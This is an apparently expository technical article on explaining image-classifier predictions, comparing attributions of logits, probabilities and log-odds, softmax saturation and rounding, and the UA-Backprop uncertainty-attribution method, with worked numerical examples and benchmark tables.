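For a unit that feeds the last layer directly, the two versions give the same result, because any common shift appears equally in both terms and cancels. In the running example, the credit becomes 1 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C. B's credit is the same with its original weights as with the ones we lowered by 3. Including the target in the average only multiplies the mean contrasts, 1.5 for A and 1 for B, by (n - 1) / n, which is two thirds here.

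Since every logit equals log p_j + log S, the adjusted credits divide up log p_t minus the average of log p_j over all classes. This quantity depends only on the probabilities, so it is no longer ambiguous. But every class counts equally in the average, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so very unlikely classes can strongly affect the result.

This can matter a lot with 1,000 classes. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.6, one rival has 0.3, and the other 998 classes share the remaining 0.1 equally. The likely rival has a rival weight of 0.75, and each of the others has about 0.00025. The table shows the credit a feature gets for adding 1 to some of the logits.

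| The feature adds 1 to the logits of | Average subtracted | Rival weights |
|---|---|---|
| the target only | 0.999 | 1 |
| the target and the likely rival | 0.998 | 0.25 |
| the target and 500 unlikely classes | 0.499 | 0.875 |
| every class | 0 | 0 |

Like the equal penalties in Contrastive LRP, subtracting the average gives almost no weight to the one rival that could plausibly win. It also halves a feature's credit because the feature supports 500 classes that couldn't. Both columns are invariant to a common shift, but so is the result of subtracting any weighted average of the logits, as long as the weights add to one. Shift invariance therefore rules out the raw logit but doesn't determine how to weight the rivals.

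Piland and colleagues prefer to subtract the plain average of the rivals' logits. They also tried subtracting the logarithm of the rivals' average exponentiated logit, whose gradient uses the rival weights. The maps from this second method differed more from ordinary Grad-CAM, by 0.006 to 0.085 depending on the network. They argue that with many classes the plain average varies less, while the alternative depends heavily on the highest rival. But their analysis treats the rivals' logits as independent draws from one distribution, and similar classes usually have similar logits. Resembling Grad-CAM is also a weak reason to prefer a method if the purpose is to correct Grad-CAM.

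The plain average did better in their test of deliberate manipulation. They fine-tuned each network so that its heatmaps highlighted the image border while its predictions stayed accurate. For three of the four networks, this changed the ordinary Grad-CAM maps at least twice as much as the maps with the average subtracted (0.232 against 0.057 for a ResNet). Subtracting the average didn't help for the fourth, ConvNeXt. Someone who knew about the defence could try training against the adjusted map.

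### What a difference between logits determines

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) extends the argument from single logits to whole heatmaps. In a network with a bias-free linear last layer, the cells of a class's HiResCAM map add up to its logit. Adding the same pattern to every class's map therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. For maps of 7 by 7 cells, that pattern has 49 numbers that can be chosen freely, whereas the logits have only one, the constant added to all of them. Setpal and Liu wanted to train networks to rely less on the background, but a penalty on background credit could change the maps without changing what the predictions depend on.

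Their solution is to use a separate map for each pair of classes, made by subtracting the rival's map from the target's. A common pattern cancels, and the maps together determine the probability:

p_t = 1 / (sum over all classes s of exp(-D_ts)),

where D_ts is the sum of the cells in the map for t minus s, or simply z_t - z_s. For s = t, this difference is zero. If a cell is zero in all of the target's difference maps, it doesn't contribute to the target's probability.

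Setpal and Liu also define a combined map that subtracts the average over all classes, as DeepLIFT does. One such map isn't enough to recover the target class's probability. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 have the same average as 4, 1.5 and 1.5, so the target's lead over the average is the same, but its probability is 0.844 in the first case and 0.859 in the second.

Using differences between logits removes the ambiguity for gradients with respect to pixels, because two networks that always give the same probabilities also have the same logit differences, and therefore the same gradients of those differences. Credit for hidden units remains ambiguous. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes how one can mix the values of a hidden layer with any invertible linear transformation, undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, and add a common shift as well. In a numerical check with 100 such changes,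 the probabilities agreed to about 13 decimal places. But mixing changes what each hidden unit represents, so even an attribution of the probability can divide the credit differently among the units.

### Evidence for a class, or the output that training shapes

Lerma and Lucas say that one can treat a classifier's logits as its real outputs and the probabilities as a convenient way of presenting them, or treat the probabilities as the outputs and the logits as a step in computing them.

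The argument for explaining the logit is that the evidence for a dog shouldn't weaken because a cat is easy to see in the same photograph. The density interpretation makes this more precise, since a logit would then measure how well the image fits the class, apart from a constant. Shrikumar and colleagues also explain logits for the practical reason that credits for a probability near one can become misleadingly small.

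The case for explaining the probability is that the training loss depends on it. For an image, this loss is usually -log p_t, where t is the correct class. Lerma and Lucas show that we can calculate how a feature affects this loss from the gradient of p_t alone, whereas with logits we need the gradients for all the classes. Some software takes logits as input to the loss and applies a softmax internally. The loss doesn't set the absolute level of a logit, so calling that level "evidence" is an assumption that was not tested in training.

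The first view fits better when each class has its own sigmoid, which turns a logit into a probability without comparing it with the others. Raising all the logits then raises all the probabilities, and the loss penalises this for the wrong classes. Oh and Noh use sigmoids to repair heatmaps. They leave the softmax classifier unchanged, train a second set of final layers with sigmoids, and draw the heatmap from those layers. This gives each logit a definite level, but the heatmap explains the new layers, while the prediction still comes from the old ones.

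## What goes wrong when a probability nears zero or one

Explaining a probability avoids the ambiguity of a raw logit, but the gradient of a probability almost vanishes when the network is confident. The gradient equals the contrast between the target and its rivals times the strength factor p_t (1 - p_t), which is tiny when p_t is close to zero or one.

Adding a bias of 8 to the target's logit in the running example changes the logits to 12, 2 and 1. The target's probability rises from 0.844 to 0.99994, and its derivative with respect to the target's logit falls by a factor of about 2,100, from 0.132 to 0.00006. The rival weights and the weighted contrasts of units A and B stay the same, but the units' credits for the probability fall from 0.23 and 0.07 to 0.00011 and 0.00003.

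Explaining a different class doesn't help, because the whole Jacobian shrinks. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that no entry can exceed 2(1 - p_max), where p_max is the largest probability. Here that limit is about 0.00012.

### Where the size of a gradient matters

The strength factor is the same for every feature of one input, so A still gets 3.2 times as much credit as B. Heatmap software usually rescales the values first, which removes the factor. In exact arithmetic, softmax saturation can't make the gradient map of a single image highlight the wrong pixels.

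Saturation matters to anyone who uses the sizes of the attributions. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows a similar effect from a different change, sorting numerical features into bins before training. The sizes of the attributions changed by up to 59 times the sampling noise of the explanation method, but the three most important features stayed the same. The binning would therefore not have affected a shortlist of those features, but it would have given quite different numbers to someone who wanted to know how much age mattered.

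Saturation can make credit misleading when it is compared across examples. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a sigmoid output whose logit is x_1 + x_2, with both inputs zero at the baseline. If x_1 is 50 and x_2 is 0, the probability rises from 0.5 to almost 1, and x_1 gets all 0.5 of the credit. If both are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each gets 0.25, so x_1 gets half as much credit even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

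Feature rankings can also change when we add up attributions from many inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) compares attributions of a model's probability with attributions of its log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 - p). It computes the probability attributions by rescaling the log-odds attributions, which shouldn't change the order of the features for any one input. But in a summary plot of many inputs, the most important features appear in a different order, because the rescaling gives some inputs more weight than others.

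The same thing happens when researchers average maps over several networks, or over noisy copies of one image. Suppose nine networks each give the target a probability of 0.99994 and have contrasts of 1 for A and 3 for B. A tenth gives it 0.844 and has the usual contrasts of 1.73 and 0.54. Averaging the contrasts gives 1.07 for A and 2.75 for B. Adding up the gradients of the probabilities instead gives 0.229 for A and 0.073 for B, almost all of it from the tenth, less confident network. This sum correctly shows how to change the average probability, but it is a poor summary of what the ten networks rely on.

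### When rounding removes the target's term

Limited numerical precision can damage even a single map. To avoid overflow, standard software subtracts the largest logit from every logit before exponentiating. The target's exponential is then exactly 1, and the software adds the rivals' much smaller exponentials to it. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything below about 2⁻²⁴ to 1 leaves it at 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this softmax collapse.

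Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculate when the target's computed probability rounds to exactly 1. They define the margin as the target's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other classes' logits. The rounding occurs at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic, and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. Without rounding, a margin of 5.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.996.

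When p_t rounds to 1, the target's own entry in the Jacobian, p_t (1 - p_t), becomes zero. The rivals' entries, -p_t p_s, stay nonzero because computing them doesn't require adding the small p_s to 1, where rounding would erase it. With logits of 12, 2 and 1, the margin is 9.7, and p_t stays below 1 in 32-bit arithmetic but rounds to 1 in bfloat16. The table shows the results in millionths. It includes unit C from the previous section, which adds 3 to every logit and so should get no credit.

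| | per unit of z_1 | per unit of z_2 | per unit of z_3 | credit of A | credit of B | credit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 62 | -45 | -17 | 107 | 33 | 0 |
| softmax in bfloat16 | 0 | -45 | -17 | -17 | -91 | -186 |

Both A and B now seem to count against the target, and C gets the most credit even though it has no effect. The row no longer sums to zero, so the attribution has lost its shift invariance. Rescaling the map afterwards would make the error easier to see but would not correct it.

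Prieto and colleagues delayed the collapse by computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic. Barron and colleagues remove it by summing the rivals' exponentials separately and setting the target's derivative to minus the sum of the rivals' derivatives. Both groups were studying training, where the missing term can stop a network from learning. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training. This makes the collapse less of a concern in 32-bit arithmetic, but a classifier can give a probability above 0.996 without an extreme margin.

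### Saturation inside the network

Saturation can also occur before the softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example in which a hidden unit computes h = max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2) from inputs i_1 and i_2, and the output is 1 - h. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit is at zero and stays there if either input changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero for both inputs, although raising them both from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. If this output were a logit, explaining the logit instead of the probability would still give zero gradients.

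Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found that saturation is common in a real image classifier. They took 30 photographs and scaled the pixels of each from black up to full brightness. The probability of the top class flattened for every photograph, even when it ended well below 1, and usually by the time the pixels reached a fifth of full brightness. The logits flattened too, as did the activations of the intermediate layers.

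In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured saturation in the logits of three networks by changing a plain grey image step by step into each of 2,500 photographs. On average, the logit had completed 90% of its rise by 28% of the way to the photograph in Inception-v3, 38% in ResNet-50 and 49% in VGG-19. After that, the pixels' gradients stayed well above zero but the logit hardly changed, so the pixels' effects must have largely cancelled out.

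Saturation inside the network is therefore worse for a heatmap than softmax saturation, because it shrinks different gradients by different factors. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph that a network classified as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The softmax factor is the same for every pixel, so it can't have caused this, and a map of the log-odds would have highlighted the same wrong places.

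Saturation can affect LRP too. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes tests on recurrent networks that the researchers built by hand, so they could control how saturated the internal units were. In one test, more saturation raised a network's accuracy from 90.1% to 96.1%, but the share of blank LRP maps also rose, from 0.2% to 2.2%.

### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

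If the softmax is the only problem, we can get rid of the strength factor by explaining a different function of the same probability.

The logarithm of the probability removes half of it. The derivative of log p_t is the derivative of p_t divided by p_t, so

grad log p_t = (1 - p_t) × [grad z_t - sum over rivals s of (p_s / (1 - p_t)) grad z_s].

The log-odds remove all of it. Since p_t and 1 - p_t have the same denominator, the sum of all the exponentials cancels when we divide one by the other:

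log(p_t / (1 - p_t)) = z_t - log(sum over rivals s of exp(z_s)).

This is the margin that Barron and colleagues use. Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is 1. Its derivative with respect to a rival's logit is minus that rival's exponential divided by the sum of all the rivals' exponentials, which is minus the rival weight. By the chain rule,

grad log-odds = grad z_t - sum over rivals s of (p_s / (1 - p_t)) grad z_s.

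This is exactly the bracket of the factorised gradient. All three quantities have the same contrast and differ only in what multiplies it.

| Explained quantity | Factor | Class 1, logits 4, 2, 1 | Class 1, logits 12, 2, 1 | Class 3, logits 12, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability | p (1 - p) | 0.132 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
| log-probability | 1 - p | 0.156 | 0.00006 | 0.99998 |
| log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

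The last column shows that a log-probability saturates only when the probability is near one. This is useful in training, where the usual loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, because a network that is confidently wrong still gets a large gradient. Wang, Liu and Liu (2021), in *Escaping the Gradient Vanishing*, point out that classifiers avoid vanishing gradients in this way, but the softmax inside an attention layer has no such loss attached.

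For a single gradient map, the choice among the three shouldn't matter. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities in Grad-CAM and could barely see a difference from the maps for probabilities, as we would expect, since the two gradients differ only by a factor of 1 / p_t. They did see a difference with a variant that combines gradients from a series of inputs, where the factor changes from one input to the next.

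For methods whose gradients tend to vanish, the log-odds are a better choice than the raw logit that Lerma and Lucas recommend, because they still compare the class with the other classes and don't change when the same constant is added to every logit. Computing them directly from the logits avoids the rounding problem, since a probability may already have rounded to 1.

*TRAK* (2023), which traces a prediction back to the training examples behind it, already explains the log-odds of the correct class instead of its probability. The loss is then log(1 + exp(-log-odds)), as in a two-class classifier, so the method can treat 1,000 classes as a single yes-or-no problem. The derivative of this loss with respect to the log-odds is -(1 - p), so the factor 1 - p appears again with its sign reversed. When *TRAK* combines several networks, it averages these factors separately from the rest of the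 calculation, mainly for numerical stability.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) measures how much the log-odds fall when a patch of an image is replaced with plausible alternatives, and calls this the weight of evidence. For a photograph of an elephant, the log-odds maps showed that the classifier used the ears to choose between the three most likely species.

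Statisticians like log-odds because evidence can be added on this scale. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) defines the weight of evidence as how much a piece of evidence changes the log-odds of a hypothesis. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) explains that in logistic regression, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If the features are independent within each class, each feature's term is its weight of evidence.

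In a classifier with several rival classes, the contrasts add up only approximately to the change in log-odds, but the sum can be close. In the running example, the contrasts of A and B add up to 2.27, and the log-odds rise by 2.38 from the point where both units are inactive. The credits for the probability added up to 0.30, although the probability rose by 0.51.

### What the log-odds cost

A large change in log-odds can produce a negligible change in probability. If we remove unit A from the original example, the log-odds fall by 1.81 and the probability falls from 0.844 to 0.468. If we remove it after adding the bias of 8, the log-odds again fall by 1.81, but the probability only falls from 0.99994 to 0.99962. A map of the log-odds gives A the same credit in both cases, although removing A has a substantial effect on the probability only in the first.

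The distortion is just as large near zero. Raising a class's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to its log-odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.999. Someone who wants to know why a network nearly chose a class would rarely care about the first change.

The size of the log-odds also depends on how confident training has made the network, which may have little to do with the evidence. Prieto and colleagues found that training kept scaling up the logits of small networks that already classified every training example correctly, because larger logits lower the loss without changing any prediction. Multiplying the logits 4, 2 and 1 by 3 raises the first class's log-odds from 1.69 to 5.95 and class 2's rival weight from 0.731 to 0.953, without changing the predicted class. Comparing log-odds between two networks is therefore risky unless their probabilities are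 about equally reliable.

Corrections that keep the log-odds finite can bring saturation back. Zintgraf and colleagues replace each probability p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, the corrected probability can't exceed 0.9992, which limits the log-odds to about 7.2. If the network's original probability is higher than this, its response to a change in the input will look smaller than it is.

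Explaining the probability has the opposite weakness, since the probability doesn't show whether the top class leads narrowly or overwhelmingly. According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), once a network's confidence passes about 0.99, one input can be ten times as far from the decision boundary as another and still get practically the same score.

With methods that compare large changes instead of taking a gradient at one point, choosing between log-odds and probability can change the sign of a feature's credit. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied models with two features using Shapley values, which credit each feature with its average effect over all orders of adding the features. When both features are at their average values and the model gives "yes" a probability above one half, both get zero credit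 in log-odds but positive credit in probability. Until a feature is added, the method averages over its possible values. Because the probability curve flattens near one, low values reduce the probability more than high values raise it, so this averaging lowers the probability. Adding the feature at its average value removes that loss, which gives it positive credit.

Kumar and Chandran conclude that the right quantity to attribute depends on what the model is for. A bank estimating how many loans will default needs the probability, while a bank explaining why it refused an application needs the decision. By the same reasoning, the log-odds suit someone who wants to know what evidence the network found, even if much of it was superfluous.

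### Whether a vanishing gradient is an error

Sarpong and Commey list saturation among the failures of attribution methods. They trace it to the local shape of the function, so it affects any method that uses only a single point. But the gradient is correct, apart from rounding errors. When the probability is 0.99994, a slight change to any unit barely changes it. Knowing this is useful to someone who wants to know whether a small disturbance could overturn the prediction.

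It is a mistake to read the tiny gradient as a tiny contribution. We can get the logits 12, 2 and 1 either by adding the bias of 8, as before, or by leaving out the bias and raising A's weight to the target from 1 to 5, which also adds 8 because A's activation is 2. The strength factor is 0.00006 in both networks.

| | credit of A for the probability | probability without A |
|---|---|---|
| bias of 8 | 0.0001 | 0.99962 |
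| A's weight raised to 5 | 0.0006 | 0.468 |

In the first network, a tiny credit for A is right in both senses, because the prediction would have been almost certain without A. In the second, the prediction depends on A, but the gradient gives A a credit of less than a thousandth. Log-odds credits are better here, at 9.7 for A in the second network and 1.7 in the first, but they don't show whether either prediction needed A. Showing that requires measuring how removing A changes the probability, or following the probability from a baseline, as path methods do.

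## Turning softmax gradients into normalised coefficients

Explaining the log-odds instead of the probabilities removes the vanishing strength factor. Another option is to keep the probabilities and replace the softmax derivatives with coefficients that can't all vanish. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) does this in a method called UA-Backprop. The method explains why a group of image classifiers is uncertain about an image by giving each pixel a share of that uncertainty.

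### Uncertainty in an ensemble

The group is an ensemble, meaning several networks with the same design but different random starting weights. An ensemble can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and it appears when all the members split probability between the same classes, perhaps because the photograph is blurred. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and it appears when each member is confident but the members predict different classes, which often happens when an image is unlike the training data.

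UA-Backprop measures aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with entropy, the sum of -p_i log p_i over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average of the members' own entropies, and the epistemic part is the rest.

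Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies inputs into ten classes. For one input, the first network gives nearly all its probability to class 1, and the second to class 2. Each prediction has an entropy of about zero, but their average gives both classes a probability of one half, which has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693. All the uncertainty is therefore epistemic. If both networks had split their probability evenly between the two classes, the total uncertainty would be the same, but all of it would be aleatoric.

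The method's first step divides the uncertainty among the classes' probabilities. This needs no gradients, because entropy is already a sum with one term per class. For the total uncertainty, class i's credit is its term in the entropy of the average probabilities. For the epistemic part, we subtract from that term the average of the members' terms for the same class. In the example, classes 1 and 2 get 0.347 each and the other eight get zero.

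The next two steps pass this credit from the probabilities to the logits, and then from the logits to the pixels. Wang and colleagues want the pixels' credits to be non-negative and add up to the uncertainty, because they regard imperfections in the input as adding uncertainty. They also want to avoid vanishing gradients.

### The coefficient rule

The softmax Jacobian doesn't meet these requirements, because its entries for rival classes are negative and all its entries are close to zero when the network is confident. In an ensemble, the least confident network can then dominate the result, as in the earlier example of ten networks.

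Dividing each derivative by the sum of its row would normally turn the row into shares, but here the sum is zero. Wang and colleagues instead put the derivatives through a second softmax:

c(j → i) = exp((dp_j/dz_i) / (p_j τ)) / (sum over all classes k of exp((dp_j/dz_k) / (p_j τ))).

The coefficient c(j → i) is the fraction of class j's credit that goes to logit i. The exponentials make every coefficient positive, and the division makes them add to one. The constant τ is a temperature, and lowering it concentrates the credit on fewer logits. Each network calculates its own coefficients and uses them to divide the same class credits. A logit's credit is the sum of what it receives from all the classes.

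The derivative is p_j (1 - p_j) for class j's own logit and -p_j p_i for any other, so dividing it by p_j τ leaves an exponent of

- (1 - p_j) / τ for the class's own logit (i = j);
- -p_i / τ for every other logit.

These coefficients are the derivatives of log p_j divided by τ, so they vanish when p_j is near one but not when it is near zero.

The exponent for class j's own logit is 1/τ - p_j/τ, so the rule can be simplified. We give every logit i a weight of exp(-p_i / τ), multiply the own logit's weight by exp(1/τ), and divide each weight by the total. For colour images, Wang and colleagues set τ to 0.55, which makes the multiplier about 6.2.

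### The closest rival gets the least

The table shows the coefficients we calculated for the running example, with logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a temperature of 0.55. Wang and colleagues don't work through numerical examples of the rule.

| Credit from | to z_1 | to z_2 | to z_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| class 1 (probability 0.844) | 0.433 | 0.265 | 0.302 |
| class 2 (probability 0.114) | 0.035 | 0.814 | 0.151 |
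| class 3 (probability 0.042) | 0.032 | 0.121 | 0.847 |

In the first row, class 2 gets the smallest share, although it is class 1's closest rival. The second softmax gives a more negative derivative a smaller share, so a stronger rival gets less credit. The rival weights, 0.731 and 0.269, rank the rivals in the opposite order.

Lowering the temperature increases the relative gap between the rival classes. At 0.08, the setting for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the first row becomes 0.894, 0.030 and 0.075. Class 3 then gets about two and a half times as much as class 2.

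Wang and colleagues expect a class's logit to get its credit mainly from that class's own probability, because they regard the softmax denominator as only a normalisation term. But the other classes affect that probability through the denominator. A rule that gives those classes any credit should presumably give more to the ones with more influence.

### The coefficients near zero and one

Suppose that class j has a probability near zero and one other class has nearly all the probability. The dominant class's weight is exp(-1/τ), each minor class has a weight of about 1, and class j's own logit has exp(1/τ). With n classes, the own logit's share is therefore

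exp(1/τ) / (exp(1/τ) + (n - 2) + exp(-1/τ)).

For ten classes and a temperature of 0.55, a class's own logit gets 43% of the credit, the dominant class's logit gets 1%, and the logits of the eight minor classes share the other 56%. At a temperature of 0.08, the class's own logit gets more than 99.99%.

The number of classes matters as much as the temperature. With 100 classes and a temperature of 0.55, the own logit's share is only 5.9%, while the 98 minor classes together receive 94%. The own share can't exceed about 6% whatever the probabilities, because the multiplier of 6.2 is normalised with 99 other weights.

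As class j's probability approaches one, all the exponents approach zero, so every logit's share approaches 1/n. The coefficients remain nonzero, but they no longer distinguish the class's own logit from the others, or a close rival from a remote one. A lower temperature only means that the probability must be closer to one before this happens.

Both limits occur in the ensemble of two confident networks that disagree. In the network that chose class 1, class 1's credit is split evenly, 10% to each logit. Class 2's credit goes mostly to its own logit and those of the eight minor classes. The results below are for this network at a temperature of 0.55.

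| | from class 1's credit | from class 2's credit | share of all the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit of class 1 | 10% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| logit of class 2 | 10% | 43.0% | 26.5% |
| each of the other eight logits | 10% | 7.0% | 8.5% |

The class to which this network assigns a high probability gets less credit than a class to which both networks assign almost none. In the other network, classes 1 and 2 swap places. Averaged over both networks, these two classes get 16% each and the eight irrelevant classes get 68% in total, although the first step gave those eight nothing.

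Lowering the temperature to 0.08 reduces the irrelevant classes' share to 40%, but the share can't fall much further because the confident class's credit is still split evenly. With 100 classes and a temperature of 0.55, the 98 irrelevant classes would get 96%.

### From logits to pixels

In the third step, Wang and colleagues make a map of the image for each logit in each network. They mainly use FullGrad, which adds the absolute value of gradient times input to similar terms for the biases inside the network. They then apply another softmax, with its own temperature, over the pixels of each map, so the map's values are positive and add to one. Finally, they multiply each map by its logit's credit, add up the maps and average over the networks.

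Every step passes on all the credit it receives, so the pixels' credits add up to the uncertainty. This property, completeness, would also hold for random coefficients that were positive and added to one, so it isn't evidence that the rule sends credit to the right logits.

Requiring credit to be positive can also mislead, because positive credits can't show that a unit lowers the entropy. Treated as an ensemble of one, the running example has an entropy of 0.524. The first two steps split this into 0.075, 0.256 and 0.193 for the three logits. If we then divide each logit's credit in proportion to the absolute value of gradient times input, unit A gets 0.23 and unit B gets 0.29. Yet the entropy would be 0.885 if A were inactive and 0.832 if B were inactive, so each unit makes the network more certain.

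The last step also loses shift invariance. Unit C, which we used earlier to raise all three logits by 3, leaves the probabilities, the entropy and the coefficients unchanged. But C contributes to every logit's map, and the method has no negative terms to cancel these contributions. With the same simplified division, C gets 0.33, or 63% of the uncertainty. Ordinary training probably keeps such shifts small, for the reasons given earlier.

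### Dividing by absolute values

A simpler way to get positive shares is to divide the absolute value of each derivative by the sum of the absolute values in its row. The rivals' entries together are as large as the own logit's, so the own logit always gets one half, and each rival gets half its rival weight:

- 1/2 for the class's own logit;
- p_i / (2 (1 - p_j)) for each rival's.

These are the absolute values of the log-odds derivatives, divided by 2. In the running example, class 1's credit splits into 0.5, 0.366 and 0.134, so the closest rival gets more than the distant one. This method has no temperature to choose, and its coefficients don't become uniform as the class's probability approaches one. If the two disagreeing networks spread their small remaining probability evenly, classes 1 and 2 would each get 39% of the uncertainty, and the other eight would share 22%.

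The choice of normalisation can change which logits appear most important. For the entropy in the running example, UA-Backprop gives the three logits 14%, 49% and 37% of the credit. Dividing by absolute values gives them 47%, 35% and 17%, so class 1's logit moves from last place to first.

Taking absolute values also has drawbacks. The target class's logit always gets half the credit, regardless of the probabilities, and rival logits get positive credit even though raising them lowers the target's probability. Softmax-Gradient LRP keeps the signs, but its starting values then sum to zero, so they can't be shares of a positive total.

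### A softmax with a different shape

Gur, Ali and Wolf (2021), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, change the probabilities before calculating gradients. They want to explain any class in a picture without letting the predicted class dominate the map. To explain class t, they first give every class i a new score,

r_i = z_t × exp(-½ × ((z_i - z_t) / σ)²),

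where σ is the largest difference between the target's logit and any other. They apply a softmax to these scores and trace the target's new probability backwards. The closer a rival's logit is to the target's, the closer its new score is too.

This reshaping reduces saturation. If the target's logit is positive, every rival's score is at least 61% of the target's. With logits of 12, 2 and 1, the first class's reshaped probability is 0.975 instead of 0.99994. Reshaping also raises the probability of an unlikely class when we explain that class. In the running example, class 3's probability rises from 0.042 to 0.381, the highest of the three.

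But the reshaped probability isn't shift-invariant, because the formula multiplies by the target's logit. The first class gets 0.603 when the logits are 4, 2 and 1. Adding 3 to each logit raises this to 0.762, although the classifier's probabilities stay the same.

The formula can also count evidence for a rival class as evidence for the target when the rival's logit is already higher than the target's. Raising the rival's logit moves it further from the target's, which lowers the rival's score. For example, if we are explaining class 3 and raise class 2's logit from 2 to 3, class 3's real probability falls from 0.042 to 0.035, but its reshaped probability rises from 0.381 to 0.401.

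Gur and colleagues tested their whole method on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by masking the pixels of each image from least to most relevant. With a good relevance map, accuracy should stay high for as long as possible, so they measured the area under the accuracy curve. For the predicted class, their method scored 38.9, compared with 37.8 for Grad-CAM and 29.9 for Softmax-Gradient LRP. For the correct class, the scores were 40.0, 39.4 and 32.4.

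This is weak evidence for the reshaped softmax, because that step is only the starting point of a method with many other parts. RAP, an LRP variant that produces similar maps for different classes, scored 38.7 on the first test without the reshaped softmax. Gur and colleagues removed several other components one at a time to see how much each contributed, but never replaced the reshaped softmax with an ordinary one.

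### How well UA-Backprop finds uncertain regions

Wang and colleagues tested UA-Backprop on four datasets of small images: MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100. They trained an ensemble of five networks for each dataset.

In their main test, which follows *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021), Wang and colleagues blurred the pixels with the most credit and measured how far the epistemic uncertainty fell. They used the 500 most uncertain images from each dataset, or 100 for MNIST, and blurred at most 2% or 5% of the pixels. For each image, they chose the blur strength that lowered the uncertainty most.

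The table shows the largest reduction, as a fraction of the original uncertainty. The middle columns are for the 2% limit, and the average covers both limits. The other methods in the table explain the uncertainty directly, without normalised coefficients. Blur IG is a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
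| UA-Backprop | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.195 | 0.625 | 0.607 |
| Blur IG | 0.305 | 0.693 | 0.184 | 0.762 | 0.581 |
| FullGrad | 0.691 | 0.555 | 0.156 | 0.565 | 0.574 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.434 | 0.632 | 0.159 | 0.649 | 0.559 |

UA-Backprop has the best average because it does fairly well everywhere, but it comes first in only one of the eight combinations of dataset and limit, CIFAR-100 at 2%. Blur IG does better on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at both limits, and FullGrad does better on MNIST. Random maps reduced the uncertainty by only 0.023 on MNIST and 0.011 on SVHN, so choosing the best blur for each image can't explain the results by itself. UA-Backprop takes 0.46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 4.06 for Blur IG.

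In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced a 10-by-10 patch of each test image with the same part of a training image, so they knew where the problem was. They kept the 200 images in each dataset whose uncertainty rose most, then looked for the 10-by-10 box with the most credit. The test did not include MNIST.

They measured the overlap between this box and the real patch as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. The overlap averaged 0.311 for UA-Backprop and 0.289 for FullGrad. It exceeded one half in 26.1% of images for UA-Backprop and 23.1% for FullGrad, so both methods usually missed the patch by this standard.

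They also used the maps to help train new networks on small samples, by giving more weight to features in regions the maps marked as informative. Average accuracy was 48.8% without maps, 51.4% with UA-Backprop's maps and 50.7% with those from integrated gradients, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the coefficient rule.

### Whether the coefficients deserve the credit

The appendix to the UA-Backprop paper includes a test of the method without normalisation. The reduction at the 2% limit fell from 0.648 to 0.471 on MNIST and from 0.629 to 0.518 on CIFAR-10, so normalisation helps. But the method normalises both the softmax derivatives and the pixel maps, and the test doesn't separate their effects. Wang and colleagues didn't try dividing by absolute values, splitting the credit evenly or leaving all of it with the class's own logit.

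They varied the temperature between 0.50 and 0.70. With the pixel temperature fixed at 0.02, the result at the 2% limit ranged from 0.622 to 0.629 on CIFAR-10, from 0.194 to 0.195 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.595 to 0.625 on SVHN. They conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the temperature within this range.

But the range is narrow. Across it, the share of a class's own logit falls only from 48% to 34% with ten classes, and from 7% to 4% with 100, when the class has a probability near zero. The range is also far from the 0.08 that they used for MNIST. They explain the different settings by saying that MNIST is greyscale and the other datasets are in colour. That could affect the temperature for pixels, but it is less clear why it should affect how credit is divided among ten classes.

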